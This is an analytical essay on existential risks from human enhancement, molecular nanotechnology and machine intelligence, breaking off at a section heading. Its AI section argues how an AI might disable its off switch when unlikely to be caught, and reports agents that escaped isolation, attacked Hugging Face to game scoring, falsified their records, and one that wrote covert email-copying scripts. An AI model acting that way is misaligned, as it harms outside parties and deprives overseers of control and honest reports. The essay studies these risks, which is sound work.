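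People have never been equal in ability, however, and political equality doesn't require them to be. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord over other people. Fukuyama could answer that aristocrats and slaveholders did claim to be superior by birth, and that they were easier to refute because they were wrong. This is a real concern, but those societies also show that a ruling group can oppress people without being superior to them.

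The philosopher Jürgen Habermas was concerned with freedom. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003 in English), he argued that people treat one another as equals partly because nobody designed anyone else. A child can challenge her upbringing and later reject it, but she can't do the same with a genome that her parents chose. She might therefore doubt that her life is fully her own, and her relation to her parents would always be unequal in this respect. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious disease, since one can presume the future person would agree.

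Critics reply that nobody chooses their own genes, and that genes set by chance reflect a child's wishes no more than genes chosen by parents. Habermas's point is that only chosen genes reflect another person's plans for the child. He may be right that this matters, but how strongly people would feel it is an empirical question. Clinics have tested embryos since about 1990, with no obvious sign that the resulting children feel less free. This is weak evidence against him, because nearly all of that testing was for disease.

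Neither harm would be existential just because it was widespread. Societies have abolished slavery and dismantled legal castes, and people who felt that their parents had designed them could still decide not to design their own children. Only if its rulers had some way to prevent revolt forever might a hereditary caste system count as flawed realization, the class of existential catastrophe in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismal form.

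Compulsory moral enhancement is the most worrying candidate, because it could change the dispositions that lead people to resist. Persson and Savulescu intend it to prevent mass murder, but a government could use the same methods to make people obedient. Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that such technology would give some people power over others, which they are much more likely to use for ill than for good. Even a machine that intervened only when somebody chose to do wrong could make people unfree, because somebody else would have the power to intervene in their choices.

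### Competition and what people value

In 2002, Bostrom outlined a scenario he called an evolutionary "whimper", in which what people now value might gradually disappear without a tyrant imposing this or anyone wanting it. People value play, art, friendship and other things that may not be the most productive use of resources. In a competitive world, those who devote resources to such things, whom he calls "hobbyists", might lose ground to others who put everything into growth.

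The hobbyists' share of total wealth can shrink even while they grow richer. For example, if two groups begin with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' wealth grows by 2% a year while their rivals' grows by 3%, the hobbyists will own 27% of the total after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. But by then they will be about 20,000 times richer than at the start, so they can enjoy as much art and play as ever. They disappear only if resources run short and the rivals can take what they own. Bostrom therefore gives property rights a large role, though he thinks that a fall in the hobbyists' share alone could be an existential catastrophe if enough potential was lost with it.

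Bostrom argues that nothing guarantees future competition will favor what people value, although past competition sometimes did. Play itself evolved, presumably because it was useful to our ancestors. The traits that succeed in future might not even require consciousness. Societies could counteract this by taxing the non-hobbyists, but a society that did so might lose out to one that didn't. He concludes that the only reliable remedy may be a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. This carries the same risk of permanent tyranny as his proposals for surveillance.

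Of the three arguments, this one describes the loss that best fits the definition of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom warns that the process could be impossible to stop once it had begun. But in his argument, the process is fast mainly because machine intelligences and uploads (human minds copied into computers) could reproduce almost instantly. Biological people need at least about 15 years to produce a new generation. In the same paper, Bostrom dismisses the fear that people might slowly evolve to be less intelligent, arguing that other developments would make the question irrelevant first.

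Gene editing would remove part of that delay, since parents wouldn't have to wait for a useful mutation to arise and spread. Shulman and Bostrom described a more drastic shortcut in 2014. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combine them, select the best of the new embryos and repeat, fitting many generations of selection into a few years. Biologists have bred mice from lab-grown eggs and sperm, but nobody has produced a human baby this way.

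### Could people change their minds?

Human generations are long, which allows time to notice a mistake, although some mistakes take a long time to appear. Zoloth points out that a pregnancy cannot be tested without an actual pregnancy and a child, and an edit that caused disease at 60 might already have passed to grandchildren. Research on CCR5, the gene that He Jiankui tried to disable, shows how hard it is to know whether an edit is harmful. In 2019 Wei and Nielsen reported that people who naturally lack a working copy were 21% more likely to die before the age of 76. They retracted the paper within months because errors in the genetic data had produced the result.

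A harmful edit would still be easier to undo than the release of a pathogen. The original sequence would survive in records and in billions of unedited people. Carriers could use embryo selection or further editing to avoid passing the edit on. Parents in different countries would also want different edits, so one mistake would be unlikely to affect everyone.

Social pressure works against that diversity. Part of the benefit of being tall, for example, comes from being taller than other people. If every family made its children 5 cm taller, no child would gain that benefit, but a child whose family refused would be at a disadvantage. This is a structural risk, because nobody has to intend the result. Parents' choices have already changed a whole population in a similar way. When ultrasound and abortion let South Korean parents act on a preference for sons, the number of boys born for every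 100 girls rose to about 116 in 1990. The ratio was back to normal by about 2007, as attitudes changed and the government enforced a ban on revealing a baby's sex. Pressure on parents can be strong, but in this case it lasted less than a generation.

South Koreans could reverse the trend because they were still able and free to want something else. A change to human biology would be much harder to reverse if it removed people's wish to reverse it, and harder still if no unedited population remained to object. No current technology comes close to making such a change to a whole population.

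### The danger of a permanent ban

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, not one particular biological species. If people changed so much that they could no longer have children with today's humans, he would not necessarily count that as a catastrophe, and he thinks it might be very desirable. He also argues that permanently ruling out any such change "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe", because humanity could never become something better.

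How much humanity would lose under a ban depends on how good those changes would be, and people who do not share Bostrom's transhumanist hopes may expect little from them. Bostrom himself estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives of normal length if a billion people lived on it sustainably for a billion years. Those lives would not require altered genes, so they would still be possible under a ban. Whether losing the alternatives would be "drastic" is therefore a value judgement that biological evidence cannot settle.

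A later parliament can repeal the present bans if editing becomes safe. The bans do disadvantage families with inherited diseases who cannot find a healthy embryo. A permanent ban would require a worldwide authority that no later generation could overrule, and an authority that powerful could also impose a harmful change on everyone.

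## How could molecular nanotechnology cause an existential catastrophe?

Molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products with atomic precision, does not yet exist beyond experiments with a handful of atoms, and it may prove impossible. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who did most to develop the idea, warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that it might lead to tiny machines that copied themselves in the wild and could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo. Drexler and others later worried more about weapons made with the technology, and about an arms race between states that could produce them very quickly.

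### From a single bond to a factory

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide. They can choose conditions that favour the reaction they want, but they can't control which individual molecules meet. In mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot to form a bond there. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they build proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a gene specifies. Drexler proposed building this way with much stiffer materials, such as diamond.

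An assembler would be a programmable machine that performed such steps repeatedly. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) describes Drexler's design for a molecular arm of 4 million atoms that would make about a million placements a second. An assembler could in principle build a second, and the two could build two more. This self-replication would make production very cheap, but it is also why people fear grey goo.

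Later designs replaced the free-standing assembler with a nanofactory, a box in which fixed machines would make small parts and pass them to larger machines, which would join them into bigger parts until the product was finished. Drexler calculated that such a system could make its own mass in products in about 1,000 seconds. It could make another nanofactory, but only while somebody supplied it with power, instructions and purified chemicals.

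Today's commercial nanotechnology is mostly different from molecular nanotechnology. It includes fine particles in sunscreen, stain-repellent coatings, and carbon nanotubes that strengthen plastics. Some of these particles may harm people who inhale them, but none of them builds anything or copies itself. The shared name has caused much confusion. According to The New Atlantis (2004), American politicians who discussed the industrial promise of nanotechnology were thinking of Drexler's version rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers.

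### Two hours, in theory

Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast replicators could consume the living world, a process he called "global ecophagy". He assumed the replicators would be built mainly from carbon, because living things, unlike ordinary rock, contain plenty of it and supply the energy to process it.

The smallest replicating machine Freitas thought plausible has two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer. It contains about 70 million atoms and has a mass of 1.7 × 10^−18 kg. An arm that places a million atoms a second needs roughly 100 seconds to place that many, so Freitas used 100 seconds as the replication time, τ. He put the mass of all life at 5 × 10^15 kg, of which about 23% is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of machines.

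If every new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the total mass grows as M = M₀ × e^(t/τ), where M₀ is the starting mass. The time to convert everything is then:

t = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^−18) = 100 × 75.6 ≈ 7,600 seconds

That is a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it can help, the population doubles every 100 seconds instead, and the process takes 109 doublings, or about three hours.

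This arithmetic is correct, but it proves very little by itself. A 10^−15 kg bacterium that doubled every 20 minutes would reach the same total in about 33 hours. Bacteria have never come close, because they run out of food, can digest only some materials, and get eaten by other organisms. A machine might avoid some of these constraints, as a mirror bacterium might, but it would still face physical limits.

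### What would slow it down

Distance limits how quickly the machines could spread. Drifting on the wind at about 10 metres a second, they would take almost a month to cover the Earth from a single release. An attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could reduce this to about 40 minutes. The time needed to spread is therefore good protection against an accident but very poor protection against a planned attack.

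A shortage of some elements would also slow the machines. Existing designs contain between 4% and 8% sulphur, whereas the human body, which Freitas uses to represent living things, contains about 0.2%. Collecting enough sulphur could make replication take up to 41 times as long, which would stretch two hours to about three and a half days. But this delay depends on the design. One component that Freitas examined is 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and he thought it theoretically possible, though very difficult, to build a replicator almost entirely from those four elements.

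Waste heat is the limit that Freitas relied on most. Building things releases heat, and machines that worked too fast would overheat the material they feed on. In his model, the Earth absorbs 1.75 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates 2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 watts into space, where T is the surface temperature in kelvins. These rates balance at 281 K, or 8 °C. At 285 K, the Earth radiates about 10^16 watts more than it absorbs from sunlight. So replicators that released 10^16 watts, roughly 500 times humanity's rate of energy use, would warm the surface by about 4 °C.

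Drexler estimated that making carbon-rich products would release about 100 million joules per kilogram unless the designers took special care to save energy. Freitas multiplied this by the total mass of life to get 5 × 10^23 joules. Releasing that much heat at 10^16 watts would take about 20 months. A faster process would run hotter and, he argued, be easier to detect.

The 20 months may be too long even on his own assumptions. Drexler's estimate is per kilogram of finished product, and only 23% of the biomass could become machines. Using the mass of the machines instead gives about 1.2 × 10^23 joules, which takes only four and a half months to release. It is also close to the 10^23 joules that Freitas says burning the whole biosphere would produce. The estimate depends even more on how efficient the machines are and how hot they let the world become. Freitas's figures for the final doubling,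 converted from seconds, are roughly:

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100 °C (water boils) | 2 weeks | 1.5 days | 20 minutes |

Drexler thought that 0.1 MJ per kilogram might be possible in theory, though nobody has a design that could achieve it.

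### Does heat guarantee a warning?

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for an effective defence. Within days, the programmer Hal Finney objected in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that the 20-month estimate assumes replicators that try to consume the biosphere unnoticed. He considered this absurd, since people would notice their cities disappearing. Replicators with no reason to hide could run hotter. Freitas also gives a case in which the world warms to 27 °C and the heat-limited stage lasts seven months. Finney calculated that machines releasing 10 MJ per kilogram would complete that stage in about three weeks. Freitas was therefore assuming that advanced machines would be less efficient than plants, which already manage 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon.

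McCluskey (2000) pointed out in a mailing list post, *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, that replicators would not have to convert everything they destroyed. He imagines a machine that turns 10% of the nearby biomass into copies of itself and cuts up the other 90% for later. Most of the heat would then come after everything was dead, and the destruction could spread about ten times faster than the heat limit would otherwise allow.

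One of Freitas's scenarios fits his conclusion badly. He describes "grey dust", solar-powered machines that float in the air and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, within about two days they would have enough combined area to shade the whole Earth. Instruments that measure sunlight could detect them at 1% of that area, but only three and a half hours before they reached all of it. Freitas replies that better dust monitors could find them much sooner, and that their growth would slow once they began to shade one another.

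Early detection helps only if somebody can then stop the replicators. Freitas expected defenders to have an advantage because they could prepare beforehand and disabling a complex machine is easier than building one. For the worst attacks, in which replicators spread quietly and then stop copying themselves to kill, he proposed about 10^21 monitoring robots that would enter every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney observed that this monitoring system would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could destroy the world long before anyone had built it. Bill Joy thought such a shield would itself be too dangerous to deploy.

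The critics have the stronger argument. Freitas showed that physics makes a two-hour catastrophe very unlikely, but his calculation doesn't show that defenders would have enough time. That depends on the efficiency of machines nobody has designed and on defences nobody has built.

### Why attention moved from accidents to weapons

An accident seems unlikely for a simpler reason, which is that a machine able to live in the wild would be extremely hard to make. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a list of five abilities it would need:

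- moving around
- a shell to keep out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals
- a complete set of blueprints, with a computer to read them
- the means to break down whatever it found into simple ingredients
- the means to build with those ingredients

A nanofactory's tiny building machines would do nothing if removed from it. Drexler and Chris Phoenix used this point in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) to argue that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, and that factories would be simpler and more productive without them. They wanted the law to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-copying machine, and thought such a ban would cost industry little.

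Engineers could add other safeguards. In a "broadcast" design, the machines carry no plans and follow signals from an outside computer. In a "vitamin" design, they depend on an ingredient that doesn't exist in nature. Freitas and Merkle think these measures would almost eliminate the possibility of the machines copying themselves outside an artificial setting. This is convincing only for machines whose makers want them to be safe. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, the source of the list of five abilities, says that manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo, but warns that irresponsible hobbyists might release it, as people release computer viruses.

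In his 2002 ranking, Bostrom put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and an accident sixth. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than a defence against it, so he expected a period in which the world would have the replicator but no defence. He also shared Joy's worry that scarcity of materials would not keep the technology out of the wrong hands. The ranking is rough, and it assumes that somebody develops the technology to maturity.

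States might be more dangerous than terrorists. Bostrom reports an argument that two rivals with nanofactories would face stronger pressure to build up weapons, and to strike first in a crisis, than the nuclear powers did. Part of the reason may be how quickly nanofactories could multiply. Suppose a nanofactory takes a day to make another. A country that starts ten days before its rival would then have about 1,000 times as much capacity, as long as it has enough power and raw materials. Each side would fear falling slightly behind, and the leader might be tempted to attack while its lead lasted. In the nuclear arms race, by contrast, producing plutonium and enriched uranium took years, which gave both sides time to see what the other was doing.

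Drexler came to regard strategic competition as a more serious problem than runaway machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler 2004), he complained that talk of such machines had drawn attention away from this competition. He and Phoenix also argued that ordinary weapons would be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract investment.

The arms-race argument is plausible, but an arms race would lead less directly to an existential catastrophe than grey goo would. Replicators that consumed the biosphere would kill everyone. A war fought with cheap and plentiful weapons might leave survivors, as a nuclear war probably would, unless the weapons included replicators or could hunt down every community. A country that won the race might also gain enough power to rule everyone else permanently, which could be an existential catastrophe without killing many people. Nobody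 can say how likely any of this is without knowing what the factories could make. The two dangers may also overlap, since Bostrom notes that military use can create accident risks that careful engineers would otherwise avoid.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that the machines were impossible. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he raised two objections, which he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. First, any reaction involves several atoms close together, and controlling them all would take more manipulating "fingers" than could fit in the space. Second, the fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom being moved might stick to them instead of being released.

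Drexler answered in an open letter published by the Foresight Institute, which he had founded to promote nanotechnology. He said that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, neither had nor needed such fingers. A machine would hold one reactive molecule in the right place, and ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction.

C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate*, published in the American Chemical Society's magazine in December 2003, advanced the dispute but did not resolve it. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to use. Drexler replied that plenty of chemistry works without water. In a letter of June 2004, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he said that none of the scientists who agreed with Smalley's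 conclusion had been willing to endorse his argument for it.

Smalley also worried that Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of escaped machines, had frightened people and so threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler's supporters suspected that Smalley wanted to protect government funding, which helps to explain why a technical disagreement became so bitter.

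Congress asked the US National Research Council to consider whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and its report, *A Matter of Size*, appeared in 2006. The committee said theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency they would achieve in practice. It did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This was a sensible verdict, since Drexler's case then rested mostly on calculation.

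### Two carbon atoms at a time

Some of the demonstrations have now arrived. In May 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. Such a microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current to make an image. Here, tall molecules standing on one surface act as the tips, and a flat silicon chip moves above them. The procedure is:

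1. Each tall molecule holds up a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap. The researchers use a voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive spots at the chosen site.
2. They remove the iodine cap, which makes the carbon pair reactive, and line the molecule up with the site.
3. They turn the voltage off and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step.
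4. When the carbon touches the silicon, a bond forms. As the surfaces separate, the bond between the carbon and the molecule breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The researchers drew an X from nine carbon pairs. They also added a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, the longest they report. Making two such chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. The chance of completing all four without a mistake is therefore about 70%.

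A companion preprint from the same company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), tested how much the molecule's design controls the result. On bare silicon, the original molecule left its carbon behind only 54% of the time. The researchers replaced its single germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom from the surface in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, and never left any carbon.

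These results answer Smalley's objections as he first stated them. A tool held a reactive fragment, put it where the researchers wanted it and released it, in a vacuum without water. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary on a website about cryonics, concludes that fat and sticky fingers were design problems rather than fundamental barriers, at least in these limited systems. Cryonicists have an interest in this conclusion because they hope nanotechnology will one day repair frozen bodies, but it seems right. The experiments do much less to resolve the uncertainties that worried the National Research Council, such as speed, energy use and the range of possible reactions.

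These experiments are also very far from producing a machine that copies itself, and nobody has yet made even one working part this way. Freitas's smallest replicator has about 70 million atoms. At one atom a minute, building it would take 133 years. For an even chance of placing every atom correctly without repairs, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million, and the best error rate for placing carbon in these experiments is about 1 in 40. Repairs are possible in principle, because researchers can inspect each step, and Blue and colleagues did remove some stray silicon atoms. But each tool molecule delivers only one pair of carbon atoms and can't be reused. Chemists make these molecules by conventional methods, and the whole process takes place in a vacuum, close to absolute zero, inside a machine that the process is nowhere near able to build.

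All of these results come from one company. Cowie and colleagues repeated each step between tens of times and more than 100 times, which makes a fluke unlikely. But they identify the structures by comparing images with simulations, so another laboratory might still explain some of them differently. Biostasis lists independent replication as an open question. The company's researchers are also not neutral about the wider programme. Freitas and his long-standing collaborator Ralph Merkle co-wrote both preprints. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* reports that the business began as Nanofactory Corporation and that Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017. The Canadian government also helped to pay for the May study.

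### Why many lists now leave it out

Bostrom put molecular nanotechnology at the top of his list in 2002, but Toby Ord's table of existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020) does not list it separately. The most obvious reason for the change is slow progress, not a discovery that made the technology safe. Four decades after *Engines of Creation*, there is still no assembler, while genetic engineering and AI have advanced enough for people to study actual systems. The technology's strongest supporters had also spent years explaining that grey goo was unnecessary and that an accident was very unlikely. Once they had persuaded people of that, the remaining worry was a more general one about new weapons, which is harder to list as a separate danger.

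Slow progress is a good reason to expect no replicators in the next decade or so, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if somebody built an assembler. The experiments of 2026 slightly weaken the case for ignoring that possibility, though they don't justify ranking it as the top risk again.

Many authors also expect advanced AI to arrive before nanotechnology. An AI system much better than people at science might develop nanotechnology itself, and a resulting catastrophe would then count as an AI risk on most lists. Whether superintelligence should come before nanotechnology is a separate question.

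Less capable AI could already help with some of the work. Machine learning is well suited to designing new tool molecules, which requires searching through many candidates and simulating how each would react. It is also well suited to interpreting microscope images, which Blue and colleagues mention as one way to identify the state of a tool. Software could also run the microscope day and night. AI has already made it much easier to design proteins, which Drexler suggested in 1981 as a first step towards molecular machines.

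But better calculation would remove only some of the obstacles. In Cowie and colleagues' experiment, calculations suggested that the carbon's bond to the tool would be very slightly stronger than its bond to the chip, so it was unclear which would break. The bond to the tool nearly always broke first, which the researchers learned by trying it hundreds of times at 4 K. To find this out, an AI system would have needed either a much more accurate simulation or the same microscope to run the trials.

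## How could machine intelligence cause an existential catastrophe?

A virus or a self-copying machine can spread quickly, but it can't work out what its opponents will do and plan around them. A sufficiently capable AI system could. Most writers who worry about this have in mind a superintelligence, a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field that matters. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

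1. Once machines are better than people at designing machines, their abilities could grow very fast.
2. The builders may end up with a machine whose goal differs from what they wanted.
3. Greater intelligence would not correct the goal.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources and to resist attempts to switch it off or change it.
5. A machine much more capable than people could succeed at both, and people would permanently lose control of their future.

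The argument that machine intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe requires machines to have the wrong goal and to resist correction. Rapid improvement makes the danger harder to handle, but it isn't necessary to the argument, since machines that improved slowly could still end up far ahead of people.

### Machines that design machines

The British mathematician Irving John Good (1966) set out the first step of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay usually dated to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", in a passage reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates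 the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. He opened the essay by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

Even if every machine can design a better one, growth need not be explosive. That depends on whether each improvement comes faster or slower than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling of ability takes a year:

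| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 25% longer | 33 years | 343 years |

In the top row, the total stays below five years however many doublings there are, until some physical limit intervenes. The numbers are made up, and there is no agreed measure of "doubling ability".

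The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that there is little reason to expect machine intelligence to grow explosively. Good ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A machine that designs faster must still wait for experiments to finish and factories to open. Computing power has also had to grow exponentially to produce steady gains in chess and weather forecasting. Thorstad adds that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have mostly offered informal arguments.

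He is right that nothing about the explosion is "unquestionable", but the chip figures weaken the case for it less than they seem to. Chip density kept doubling because companies hired more researchers, and the number of automated researchers could grow far faster than the number of human ones. A few quick doublings of machine intelligence before growth slowed might also be enough for machines to surpass people.

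The companies that build AI already use it in their own research. Anthropic says that its model Claude now writes most of the company's code, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a September 2026 essay that AI might speed up the building of its own successors so much that safety measures fall behind, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

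Writing code is only part of research, and AI could do a large share of research without speeding it up much. If AI did half of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go at most twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. At 90% the limit would be 10 times, and at 99%, 100 times. Acceleration could therefore stay modest for a long time and then rise steeply, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments held it back.

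People can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a trial published in July 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved since, so the trial is weak evidence about how much they help programmers today, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own impressions. Machines now help to design their successors, as Good expected, but nobody has shown that each round of design is making the next one faster.

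### A wrong goal, competently pursued

In 2002, Bostrom gave an example of the second step. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing that person in the process. This happens because its designers gave it a goal without the many conditions that a human assistant would take for granted.

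Much simpler systems make the same kind of mistake. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to race. Instead, the program circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets. The boat crashed repeatedly, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

A machine clever enough to be dangerous would probably understand what people had meant, but it could understand what they wanted without wanting it too, as a con artist does. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood moral truths would be moved by them. If so, the thesis is false, but clever people have done enough evil that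 it would be unwise to rely on intelligence to make a machine moral.

A better objection is that the thesis only concerns what is possible. In practice, companies train their systems on human writing and human judgements, so the systems may end up with fairly human aims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI system is very unlikely to end up with the goals its developers intended. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that engineers don't write a modern AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and they can't read from those numbers what it is pursuing. Their main comparison is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. Once people could invent new foods, they could satisfy their tastes without getting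 the energy that had made those tastes useful.

The comparison with evolution is good evidence that training can instil something other than its target. It is much weaker evidence of how far the result will diverge from the target, because developers can inspect and retrain a system as they go, which evolution could not do. The claim in the book's title also depends on the divergence being practically inevitable and fatal, which an analogy can't establish.

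### Why a machine might resist correction

A machine with the wrong goal would do little harm if people could notice the mistake and correct it, but the machine may have reason to resist. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom later, that machines with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. A machine can usually do more towards its goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal, and acquires money, computing power and materials. It could therefore resist being switched off without any fear of death. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on because it can't fetch the coffee once it's switched off.

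Suppose a machine would have a 95% chance of completing its task if left alone, but there is a 10% chance that its overseers will shut it down. If it cooperates, its chance of success is 85.5%. If it disables its off switch unnoticed, its chance rises to 95%, but if the overseers catch it trying, they always shut it down. Sabotage therefore improves its chance of success only if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Without any change in its goal, the machine would cooperate while it was weak and resist once it was strong, so its good behaviour while weak would be poor evidence of what that goal was.

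Unlike any other technology, a badly built AI system might learn what inspectors check, mislead them, and copy itself to somewhere they can't reach. A pathogen can evolve resistance to a drug, but it doesn't anticipate the next one. Societies usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but they might mistake the early failures of such an AI system for successes.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans want to dominate one another because they evolved as social primates, and that intelligence alone produces no such drive. They are probably right, but Russell's robot doesn't need that drive. A stronger objection is that instrumental convergence applies only to machines with aims that extend over time. A system that aimed only to answer the present question within the next minute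 would have little use for money or self-preservation. However, companies are now training AI agents, systems that work in many steps with little supervision, to carry out longer and longer tasks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

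OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the investigators concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assignment. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check them. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small.

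This strongly supports the claim about wrong goals, because OpenAI wanted to measure a skill and the agents pursued the score. It also partly supports instrumental convergence, since nobody told the agents to seek allies, outside access or concealment, yet they sought all three to get a score. The falsified records are an early, crude example of an error that makes itself harder to detect.

The incident gives only limited support to the full argument. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they sought power for any longer-term purpose. OpenAI had set them a hacking task, which was designed to bring out a readiness to break into systems. They also did not resist being stopped in any lasting way, since the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. Less reassuringly, OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, about a week later, according to IBTimes UK.

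METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. This criticism of the word is fair, because the agents were following an incentive created by OpenAI's test, but the theoretical argument never required malice. A stronger reason to avoid the word is that it encourages people to blame rogue machines for ordinary failures. After computer failures at several large American organizations in November, the Homeland Security Secretary said that a contact suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK reports that the evidence pointed instead to causes such as a router installation and a software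 bug.

The July attack was not an isolated case. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

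A safety measure may have caused a fault in one small incident involving an OpenAI agent. The agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

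METR assessed the most capable internal systems of four companies in February and March. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations but could not have made them withstand a determined effort to shut them down. After July, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

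### A model OpenAI did not release

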